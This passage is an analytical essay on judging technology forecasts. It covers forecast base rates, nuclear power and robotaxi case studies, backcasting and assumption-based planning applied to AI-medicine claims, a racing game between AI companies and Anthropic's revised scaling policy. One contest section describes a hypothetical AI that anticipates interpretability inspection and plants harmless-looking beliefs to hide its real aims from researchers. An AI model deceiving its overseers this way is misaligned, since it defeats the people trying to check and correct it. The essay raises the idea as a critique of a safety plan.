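A forecast with a deadline can fail because the event never happens or because it happens at another time. Mullins, whose study is the best source on this difference, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By that test, 152 of the 423 forecasts (36%) succeeded, but 236 of the events (56%) had happened at some point. So about a fifth of the forecasts were wrong only about the date, and 44% described something that hadn't happened.

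Forecast events that did happen came earlier than predicted about as often as they came later. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found the same in an earlier set of technology forecasts. It also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when it would happen.

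In Mullins's data, events that experts had forecast happened about six years sooner than expected. This doesn't show that experts are too pessimistic, because timing error can be measured only for events that happened, and 39 of the 58 expert forecasts were for events that never did. Nearly all of these forecasts also came from a single 1964 report, which predicted some things that already existed, including a lightweight rocket weapon much like the bazooka of 1942.

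Other collections suggest that forecasters are usually too early. *Eighty-two named predictions* (Cuth, 2026) lists confident, dated predictions about technology since 1940. Most missed, and a handful came true years late. Cuth concludes that people consistently underestimate how long it takes to bring a hard technology into wide use. He chose the predictions for their confidence, so they can't show how forecasters do in general, though his conclusion may hold for confident people with something to launch.

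Until the predicted event happens, nobody can be sure whether a missed forecast was late or wrong. A forecaster who says it was only late should be able to point to progress since the original date. Kurzweil has pushed back his date for indefinite life, but the yearly gain in life expectancy never approached the figure his forecast required.

### Cheap nuclear electricity

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said it was "not too much to expect" that people's children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Some historians think he meant nuclear fusion. Businesspeople were more specific. *When trying to predict the future, watch for 'dog poop'*, by Lorenz and Wright, quotes a boiler industry representative who claimed in 1955 that a home reactor could run for six years on about $300 of fuel. The head of a vacuum cleaner company expected nuclear-powered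 models within ten years.

Strauss was right that reactors could supply electricity on a large scale. They now produce around 9% of the world's electricity and about two thirds of France's. What failed was the promise about price, and it left out at least three things:

- **Costs.** Uranium is cheap, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, and customers also pay for the grid. Free fuel would not have made electricity free. American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average, according to the US Congressional Budget Office.
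- **Regulation.** Safety rules tightened while many plants were under construction, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Builders had to redo work and pay interest for longer. People still argue about how much of the extra cost was avoidable.
- **Public consent.** Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 voters rejected nuclear power by 50.5% to 49.5%, and the plant never opened.

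Numerical forecasts went wrong too. Muehlhauser lists a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is so low that it presumably refers to nuclear plants. In 2000 the European Union, by then much larger, had about a third of the forecast capacity.

Strauss's forecast could fail even if he was right about nuclear physics. A reader in 1954 could have accepted everything he believed about reactors and still asked what a plant would cost, who would set the rules and whether the neighbours would agree to it.

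### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a more hopeful case, because some of the forecasts that looked wrong in 2020 now look late. The best-known promises of the 2010s failed in different ways:

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will experience driverless cars within about five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 | Late by about three years |
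| Ford, 2016: a high-volume driverless vehicle in commercial ride services in 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, shut down in 2022 | Wrong about Ford |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: private car ownership will all but end in major US cities by 2025 | Most households in those cities still own cars | Wrong about the effect |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in service in 2020 | Wrong about the date and the scale |

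Of the four forecasts, only Brin's was about the technology alone, and it came closest. Ford's depended on a particular company continuing to fund the work, and Zimmer's depended on millions of people giving up their cars.

Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports state data showing about 357,000 a week in California alone in September. The cars had no passenger for nearly half their miles, so the number of rides is weak evidence that they reduce traffic. The evidence for a safety benefit is stronger. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

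Even so, a good average did not guarantee permission to drive everywhere. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them entered a construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets but kept operating on city streets (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Whether driverless cars have "arrived" therefore depends on the outcome a forecaster named. A forecast of paid rides in several cities has come true, but a forecast of cars that can go wherever a human driver can has not.

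The promises made about self-driving cars in the 2010s mostly left out rare situations, such as unusual roadworks, which a demonstration on a good day doesn't test. They also left out the regulators who decide how many mistakes are acceptable. Both omissions involved things that delayed the cars but didn't show that self-driving was unworkable.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gives his impression that educated opinion has almost always greatly underestimated what would become technically feasible. He notes that in 1955, Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good were among the few intellectuals who thought machines could reach general intelligence. He thinks futurists judged feasibility better, but often expected technologies too soon and were as bad as everyone else at predicting social consequences.

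Some optimists have also done well. About 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right, according to Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, although "at least partly" is a generous standard. Wise found that predictions of no change were as accurate as predictions of change, so a reader wouldn't gain much accuracy just by assuming that nothing will change.

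Recent forecasts about AI in mathematics were often too cautious. In 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said more than 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One event can't prove an 8% forecast unreasonable, but both men thought this outcome unlikely even though they took rapid progress in AI more seriously than most people did.

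Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems he had seen to resist AI for "several years at least". The leading models solved fewer than 2% at first, but the best solved about 40% of the main set by the end of 2025. AI has since solved open research problems.

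These misses should make people more willing to believe ambitious forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but they provide less support for forecasts of benefits. A computer or a mathematician can check a proof soon after an AI writes it, and nobody has to run a clinical trial, build a factory or change a law first. A new drug needs most of those steps, so rapid progress in mathematics could leave the time between a discovery and a cure almost unchanged.

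### What the record supports as a base rate

A base rate is how often claims of the same kind have come true. For a specific technology forecast made ten or more years ahead, a base rate of about 40% seems a sensible starting point. If the forecast extends a long, measured trend in computing, Albright's figure of about 80% is better. For forecasts of effects on the economy or society, the success rates in Mullins's study and among the science fiction writers' predictions suggest a base rate between 20% and 35%. A reader should then adjust the base rate for what is known about the particular claim.

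Amodei's November 2026 forecast that four groups of diseases will be relics of the past in less than a decade combines several of these categories. It depends on progress in AI, which belongs to computing, where forecasts have done well. But the predicted outcome is an effect on health, and the forecast is correct only if all four groups disappear on time. Its starting probability is therefore below 20%, probably far below, before considering any evidence about AI and medicine. A forecast that AI will design many promising drug candidates by the same date would have a much higher starting probability.

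These figures are rough. Most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities, the graders used different standards, and Mullins could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts she considered clear enough to assess. She found similar success rates for longer and shorter forecasts, but this doesn't show that they are equally reliable, because she allowed longer forecasts a wider margin of error. A 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still succeed. Fye et al. found that shorter forecasts were more accurate.

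The base rates apply to P(Y), the chance that the outcome happens at all. They are little help in estimating P(Y|X), the chance that it happens if the condition is met, because the graders rarely recorded whether a forecast failed even though its condition held or because the condition never came about. Someone can therefore accept a low base rate for the end of cancer and still think cancer is likely to end if powerful AI arrives soon. A low base rate also can't refute a hope, because people can hope for an outcome however unlikely it is.

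Amodei could also object that past technologies didn't do research, so their record understates what AI will achieve. He may be right, and old forecasts can't settle the question. But many futurists up to the 1970s expected computers to solve any problem that took thought or calculation, and they were wrong about a great deal even though computers improved enormously. To justify a probability well above the base rate, an optimist would need to explain which of the usual delays AI will shorten, and by how much.

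## Working backwards from a good outcome to what it requires

To explain which delays AI will shorten, an optimist needs a list of where delays could occur. People who build that list forwards from today tend to start with what they know best, which for AI companies is AI. Working backwards from the promised benefit makes it harder to skip the later steps, such as paying for a treatment and getting it to patients.

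The claim "AI-made medicines reach the poorest countries within ten years" is too vague to work back from. It resembles Amodei's claim about how soon the health benefits of AI could reach poor countries. "AI-made" could mean that AI designed the drug or that it helped with the paperwork, and "reach" could mean only that one hospital in the capital stocks it. Suppose the claim means that by the end of 2036, public clinics in most low-income countries routinely prescribe at least one medicine that AI designed. This reading is modest because it requires only one medicine.

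### Backcasting

Backcasting began as an argument about electricity. In the 1970s, energy forecasters extended past growth in consumption and concluded that countries would need many more large power plants. The energy analyst Amory Lovins proposed describing a desirable energy future and then working out which policies could lead to it. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in 1982. According to Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would involve, rather than produce blueprints.

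Robinson's full procedure has six steps. The planner decides what the study is for, sets targets and constraints for the end year, describes the present system, lists the outside factors to take as given, builds the scenario and studies its impacts. If the scenario is physically impossible or would do too much harm, the planner revises it and tries again.

A reader who is checking someone else's claim can use a shorter version: fix the outcome, ask what must be true just before it, and repeat until the present. The last task is to mark every step that nobody has yet undertaken. Here is the chain for the medicines claim, with invented dates:

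| By the end of | What must be true | Has anyone undertaken it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | Public clinics in most low-income countries routinely prescribe the medicine | No |
| 2035 | Those clinics have the medicine in stock, and staff who can diagnose the disease | In part: health ministries run the clinics |
| 2034 | National regulators have approved the medicine, and somebody has agreed to pay for it | No |
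| 2033 | Factories are making it at a price the buyer can afford | No |
| 2032 | Trials have shown that it is safe and works | No |
| 2028 | A company or funder has chosen the candidate and started human trials | In part: companies do this for some diseases |
| 2027 | AI has designed a promising candidate | Yes: AI and drug companies are working on this |

"No" means that a step still depends on somebody's future decision. It is not a criticism of anyone, because the medicine doesn't exist yet. Some of these decisions could come early. For instance, if a donor promised now to buy any medicine that meets a set standard, the 2034 entry would change to "in part".

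Only the bottom row is mainly about AI, though AI might speed up several of the others. The chain allows four years for trials. If they take seven, as they easily could, and every later step slips by the same amount, the medicine arrives three years late. If Amodei is right that AI could help cut trials to about a year, there are three years to spare. Two people who disagree about the claim may therefore mostly disagree about how long trials will take, which is much easier to investigate.

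It helps to read the finished chain forwards as well. Hines, Schutte and Romero describe doing this for the US Forest Service in *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting*. They started from three scenarios for North American forests in 2090, worked 12 factors, such as technology and climate, back to 2060 and then to 2035, and checked whether each path also made sense when read forwards from 2035. In the medicines chain, reading forwards shows that factories don't have to wait for the trials to finish. Governments paid for Covid vaccines before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and a funder willing to take the same risk could save a year or more here.

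A backcast can show which requirement matters most. In *Back to the Future*, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) worked out how the Danish region of Zealand could run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. They expected annual energy demand to rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050 without intervention, while local renewable sources could supply only 129. Efficiency measures could cut the 2050 demand to 75. The plan therefore needs at least 58 of the possible 112 petajoules of savings, and more in practice because some energy is lost in conversion. The region also had no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have had to carry out the plan.

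The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg thought backcasting was most useful for persistent problems that need major change, where present trends are part of the problem and there is time to develop alternatives. The medicines claim fits in one respect, since part of the problem is that companies tend to develop drugs for people who can pay. But its ten-year horizon is short for backcasting. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years, long enough for countries to replace their power plants or reorganise their health services. Over ten years, an optimist mostly has to work with the regulators and clinics that exist now.

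The Swedish researchers Höjer and Mattsson suggested making an ordinary forecast first, and backcasting only if the forecast shows the desired outcome is unlikely. That order also seems right for readers assessing claims about AI, because the base rate gives a first idea of how likely the outcome is, and working backwards shows what would have to change.

### Assumption-based planning

Backcasting produces a list of requirements but doesn't rank them. For that, a reader can borrow a method that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planning for a single most likely future had stopped making sense. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

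1. Find the important assumptions behind a plan.
2. Ask which of them plausible events could break within the planning period.
3. Choose a signpost for each, meaning an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption is becoming weaker or stronger.
4. Choose shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true (or to make it fail, if failure would help).
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

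In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan would have to change much were the assumption false. One Army plan assumed that American forces would fight alongside allies. The plan would stay the same if they fought alone, so this assumption wasn't load-bearing, even though the Army had spent a great deal on preparing to fight with allies. The plan also assumed that the Army's long-range weapons would work well. That assumption was load-bearing, because the plan would be in serious trouble if they didn't.

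The Army's planners had not written down that second assumption. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the plan, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. They published a sample of nine and judged that only the implicit ones in it were arguably important. This is a small sample from one plan, but it suggests that readers shouldn't rely on an author's own list of caveats.

The second step needs a deadline, because almost any assumption could fail eventually. For the medicines claim, the deadline is the end of 2036, and at least four assumptions seem both essential to the claim and likely enough to fail by then to matter. The thresholds below are invented but specific enough to check.

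| Assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Shaping action | Hedging action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody develops a medicine that poor countries need | At the end of 2028, fewer than five AI-designed drugs for diseases common there are in human trials | Fund research on those diseases | Look for AI-designed drugs for rich countries that would also be useful in poor ones |
| Trials take no more than four years | At the end of 2030, none of those drugs is in a final-stage trial | Prepare trial sites and recruit staff now | Spend more on delivering existing medicines in the meantime |
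| The price is low enough for poor countries or donors | At the end of 2032, the patent holder has not licensed a low-cost manufacturer | Require such a licence as a condition of research grants | Raise money for a subsidy |
| Clinics can diagnose the disease and deliver the drug | At the end of 2030, fewer than half of public clinics in those countries can test for the disease | Train staff and supply tests | Favour drugs that work in a single dose and need no refrigeration |

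The last two columns are easy to confuse. In the book, Dewar describes someone who plans to drive to dinner in an unreliable car. Taking the car in for repair is a shaping action, while asking whether a neighbour's car would be free that evening is a hedge. Hedges are usually harder to think of, because the planner has to imagine that the assumption has already failed.

Reasonable people can agree on whether a good signpost has been reached. "Growing interest in affordable medicines" is too vague, since almost any conference could count. A good signpost also appears early enough for someone to act on it. The clinic signpost is set for 2030 because training staff takes years, and discovering the problem in 2035 would be too late.

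The table omits the assumption that AI will keep getting better at designing drugs because the claim doesn't depend on it. The claim requires only one successful medicine, and today's AI can already help design candidates that reach human trials. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the outcome would become less likely, but the plan would hardly change. Amodei's much larger "basic prediction" about biology does depend on continued improvement.

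### Vision assessment

Vision assessment, an approach associated with the researchers John Grin and Armin Grunwald, helps separate disagreements about whether a claim's steps will happen from other disagreements about the claim. It sorts the content of a vision of future technology into established knowledge, expected developments, assumptions and values. Grunwald applied it to the more futuristic ideas about nanotechnology, where present knowledge supported only a small part of what people were promising.

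The medicines claim contains all four:

- **Established knowledge:** AI can help design drug candidates, and many useful medicines already fail to reach people in poor countries.
- **Expected developments:** AI will design more and better candidates, and trials may become faster.
- **Assumptions:** Patent holders will license the drug cheaply, and clinics will be able to use it.
- **Values:** Poor patients should share in the benefits of AI, and new medicines are a good use of the money.

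Each kind of content needs a different response. A reader can check the knowledge today, ask for a probability for the expected developments, and use signposts to monitor the assumptions. Evidence alone cannot settle the values. Someone might accept every step in the chain and still think that donors should spend the money on delivering old medicines, which needs no breakthrough. More evidence about AI would not answer that objection.

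The sorting also exposes estimates that are stated as facts. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a report that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks, a number somebody estimated from indirect evidence. The claim "AI cuts drug development time in half" deserves the same suspicion if the person making it has measured only the design stage.

### A contest that fixed the outcome in advance

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, ran a $100,000 worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to write a vivid and plausible history in which people had solved AI alignment by 2045 and things had turned out well, regardless of how likely they thought that was.

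One finalist's entry centered on a plan to frighten governments into cooperating. Researchers would learn to decode how an advanced AI stores its knowledge, then query that knowledge directly. They might ask whether anything like humans would still be walking around in a hundred years if the AI were given unmonitored access to the internet. If the answers were alarming, the researchers would show them to world leaders, who would stop racing to build more powerful AI and work together on a safe version.

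Working backwards from the good outcome shows where each step came from. Alignment takes time, and getting that time requires countries to stop racing. For that to happen, their leaders must be convinced of the danger, which requires evidence that nobody can dismiss. A confession from the AI itself would provide that evidence.

The finalist then published a long appendix of doubts. The most serious was that an AI expecting this kind of inspection might arrange a harmless set of beliefs for researchers to find and keep its real aims hidden. The finalist had noticed the problem before the deadline but put it aside to finish the entry, hoping that some AIs might not think of the trick. In the appendix, the finalist suggests a few ways to address the problem and admits that none of them solves it. They also defend the plan by arguing that the method wouldn't need to work every time, since one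 clear confession might be enough to alarm governments.

The entry also described an international convention that agreed on how to combine everyone's preferences after a week of relaxed discussion. The finalist didn't really expect this, and included it partly because a prophecy of endless conflict could be self-fulfilling. That is a respectable reason to include the convention in a hopeful story, but not in a forecast.

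Because the outcome was fixed, the finalist had to find a way past each obstacle, whereas a forecaster could have concluded that the outcome was unlikely. A contestant can also stop looking once one way seems good enough for the story. The finalist regarded misaligned AI as the default outcome unless people prepared for it, but nobody could have guessed that from the ending. Even a hundred entries in which people solve alignment wouldn't show how likely they are to solve it, because every entry had to end well.

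The contest was still useful because it led someone to write down a plan specific enough to criticise, and then to criticise it. A reader trying to judge the chances would learn more from the appendix than from the story, because the appendix identifies the assumptions the plan depends on.

### Where the method breaks down

A patient writer can find a path to almost any outcome. In 1954, someone could have described a path to electricity too cheap to meter in which every step was possible, yet electricity never became that cheap. In *Methods of future and scenario analysis* (2008), Kosow and Gaßner suggest judging scenarios by their plausibility, consistency, clarity, distinctness and transparency. A scenario can do well on all five criteria and still be very unlikely.

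One check is to describe a path to the opposite outcome in equal detail. This is easy for the medicines claim: the trials succeed, but the patent holder charges too much and no donor covers the difference. That single failure is enough to prevent the good outcome, which depends on every step succeeding. The same check applies to pessimistic claims, since a detailed path to a catastrophe doesn't show that it will happen.

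A second weakness is that people rarely list an assumption that everyone around them shares. Dewar warns that assumptions can become so habitual in an organisation that nobody can challenge them. In 2000 he and his colleagues told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. The man was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market began to fall before the company had finished.

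Dewar's remedy is to show the list to outsiders and tell them that these are all the assumptions the planners could think of, to invite them to add one. The choice of outsiders matters because a second team of AI researchers might add little to the medicines list, while a nurse from a rural clinic would probably ask about diagnosis straight away.

A complete list of requirements is not evidence that anyone will meet them. The Zealand study found that people could save 112 petajoules a year, but that finding is little help in predicting whether they will. A long, careful list may even make an outcome feel more likely, although every requirement is another thing that can go wrong. Readers can use the list to ask questions, starting with who would have to take each step that no one has taken responsibility for, and why they would want to.

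### Do these methods improve plans or judgement?

There is some evidence that backcasting, or working backwards from a desired future, changes what people do, but very little that it makes anyone's judgement more accurate. Quist followed up three Dutch backcasting projects five to ten years after they ended. Two of them, on alternatives to meat and on combining farming with other uses of land, led to considerable further activity, mostly in research, although food companies also invested in new meat substitutes. The third, on household food, led to very little. Even the two successful projects had produced only niche activities, most of them funded by the government.

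Quist had worked on the meat project and run the household project, so he was partly assessing his own work, though he says plainly that the household project failed. A bigger limitation is that nobody knows what would have happened without the projects. Interest in meat substitutes might have grown anyway.

He also found that projects with a single vision of the future tended to lead to more follow-up than projects with several, and that a committed champion helped. If that holds more widely, it is awkward to use backcasting for both motivation and judgement. A single vision with an enthusiastic champion may be the best way to get people to act, but people estimating the odds need to consider several futures and listen to someone who doubts the favoured one.

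Working out the steps toward a good outcome seems to expose disagreements that people can overlook when they only share a vision of it. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop in which people from several sectors imagined desirable futures and then planned how to reach them. Once the participants turned their aspirations into actions, they disagreed about whether openness was a goal in itself or a means to something else, whether it should be mandatory, and whether it was enough without good governance. It is useful to discover these disagreements before spending money, but the workshop didn't test whether the resulting plans were any better.

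The evidence for assumption-based planning comes mainly from its developers. Dewar writes that a typical application uncovers one or two load-bearing assumptions that the planners had missed, but admits that the surprises the method has prevented are hard to count. In 1993, Dewar and colleagues conceded that following one plan over time proves nothing unless a competing plan runs alongside it. They proposed judging the method by whether planners found it useful, which is a much easier test to pass.

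## Checking who must act and whether they have reason to

Each "No" in the table for the medicines claim stands for a decision that somebody still has to make. Four questions help a reader judge whether they will make it:

- Who acts? The answer should be a person, company, government or other body that can take a decision.
- Can they? They may need legal power, money, skill or time.
- Do they gain by it? The gain has to matter to them, and to beat what they could get by doing something else.
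- What do others do in response? Rivals, customers, voters and courts may help, resist or find a way round.

For factories to make the medicine at a price that poor countries can afford, the patent holder usually has to license a low-cost manufacturer, which takes only a contract. The patent holder would lose few sales, since those countries couldn't pay the full price anyway, but it may fear that cheap copies will be sold in rich countries. The manufacturer won't build a production line until a donor promises to buy, and the donor may want to see the price before promising. The step therefore requires three decisions, and each party has a reason to wait for the others.

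Many optimistic claims leave out who must act. In Amodei's "if we do this right", "we" could mean Anthropic, all AI companies, the US government or everyone, and these groups have very different powers and interests.

### A formal test of plausibility

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, turn similar questions into rules that a computer can apply. Their program takes a list of actors, what each one wants and what each one can do, then searches for the outcomes that a short chain of events could reach. It accepts a chain as plausible only if it meets these conditions:

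- Each action is possible at the point where it happens.
- Each action serves the goals of the actor who takes it. It can do this directly, by replying to something another actor did to them, or by starting a chain that leads to one of those.
- The events form one story. Every action after the first depends on an earlier event, replies to one or undoes one, and an event that nobody chooses, such as an accident, must lead to somebody's later action.
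- There are no loops, so nobody acts from a situation that the story has already passed through.

To check goals, the program gives each actor *g* a score, u_g, for every possible state of the world. An action directly serves its actor if u_g(after) > u_g(before).

The researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis. War breaks out, an oil-importing country resupplies its ally, and a cartel of oil producers imposes an embargo on the importer. The importer's score rises from 1 to 2 when it resupplies the ally, then falls back to 1 under the embargo. The program still accepts the embargo because the cartel imposes it and the cartel's own score rises from 0 to 1. If the analyst had not recorded that the cartel wanted an embargo, the program would have rejected the whole story. Someone who writes "and then the leading company shares its safety research" without giving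 a reason has left out the same kind of information.

In a larger example, the researchers started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Five of the 15 possible pairs of countries ended up at war in at least one scenario. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars about one time in 45. But anyone who read the news in 2021 could have done better than chance. The researchers also built the model after the wars, and they offer the result as an illustration rather than a test.

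Some of the stories are also hard to believe. In the one that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support, but in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones. Abdelwahed and colleagues say that plausible does not mean likely, and that the conditions are only as good as the goals the analyst writes down.

The rule about goals also ignores what an actor could have gained by doing something else, because it only compares the actor's position before and after an action. An AI company, for example, might gain by slowing down but gain more by speeding up.

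### When two companies prefer caution and both race

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to be cautious or race. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the companies themselves, with A's number first.

| | B is cautious | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 2. They would both have preferred the 3 that joint caution offers. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. (Game theorists call this version the prisoner's dilemma.)

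A scenario in which "the companies agree to be careful" therefore needs more than the agreement, because each company gains by breaking it. If A promises to be cautious whatever happens, B will still race and leave A with 1. A promise by A to copy B works better, if B can see what A does and believes the promise. B then has to choose between joint caution, worth 3, and joint racing, worth 2. A penalty of 2 for racing would also work, because it would cut the rewards for racing from 4 and 2 to 2 and 0, but somebody must have the power to impose it on both companies.

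The real payoffs may favour caution more than these do. If A thinks that racing alone could cause a disaster, it may value that result at less than 3, and then trust between the companies would be enough. A company that is cautious alone may also lose less than the table assumes. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was holding back its next model, and its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Accounts differ on what was delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a later release, to allow time for stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training.

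One day's share price is weak evidence about the payoffs. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the model was unusually capable, or thought that six weeks would cost little. A year's delay while competitors released new models every few months would be a much harder test.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has used the collective-action problem to justify rewriting its main safety policy. It published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Most readers took this to mean the company would stop if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did.

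Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The split looks like this for three of the capabilities that it worries about:

| What AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every leading developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
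| Help expert-backed teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security against theft by states |
| Do the work of large, top-tier research teams | Run ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and publish reports on the risks | Make a strong argument that top-tier states, malicious employees and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |

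Anthropic reasons that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. In the payoff table, this is the case where A is cautious, B races and A gets 1. Anthropic adds that the situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The company still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The company will then match their safeguards or wait until it can. This second promise resembles A's promise to copy B.

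The old commitment was already conditional, though few people noticed, and the rewrite made this explicit. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which they wrote for the research organisation GovAI but which gives only their own views. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

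The new policy also reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if others fell short. Now it starts with looser ones and tightens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either case applies, and the looser requirements would then stay in place, whereas under the old policy the strict ones would have.

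Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. A company that publishes a report admitting the risk is too high, and then deploys the model anyway, will not cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Much of the new system relies on Anthropic to set its own goals and judge its own progress. They argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

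Their view became more favourable once they compared the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which it believed would leave it behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they prefer to a promise it wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that it would ever pause. They also welcome the list of dated safety goals and the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The company met one of the goals early in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

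Their case for honesty is convincing, but honesty alone doesn't make a good outcome more likely. An author whose scenario counted on Anthropic to stop when its safeguards fell short can no longer assume that, and now has to explain why competitors would be careful too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can also change the policy's contents at any time, so everything depends on trust.

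Later versions soften the change slightly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This expresses an attitude rather than a commitment, but the delay in November suggests that the statement is sincere. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

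### What OpenAI's researchers did when they lost access to a model

People also adapt to restrictions, sometimes within days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it then let researchers run the model only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips used for work on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the number used for other classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

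These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the sample, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that when new controls arrive, researchers will naturally find other uses for computing power because it stays valuable. The figures cover only reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and error) during one week at one company. They are consistent with researchers switching to other models but can't prove that they did.

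The restriction served its purpose, which was to keep a possibly dangerous model in a secure place, and experiments on weaker models may well be safer. But someone who expected it to slow OpenAI's research overall would have been mostly wrong. A scenario in which governments restrict the most capable models to gain time has to cover what happens to the chips. Limits on total computing power would be harder to get round than limits on one model, though companies would also fight them harder.

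### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei offers a "current guess" at how democracies could stay ahead of autocracies. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually its adversaries would find it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing. This is a proposed strategy rather than a forecast, and Amodei admits it would be very difficult.

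| Step | Who acts, and can they? | Do they gain by it? | How might others respond? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
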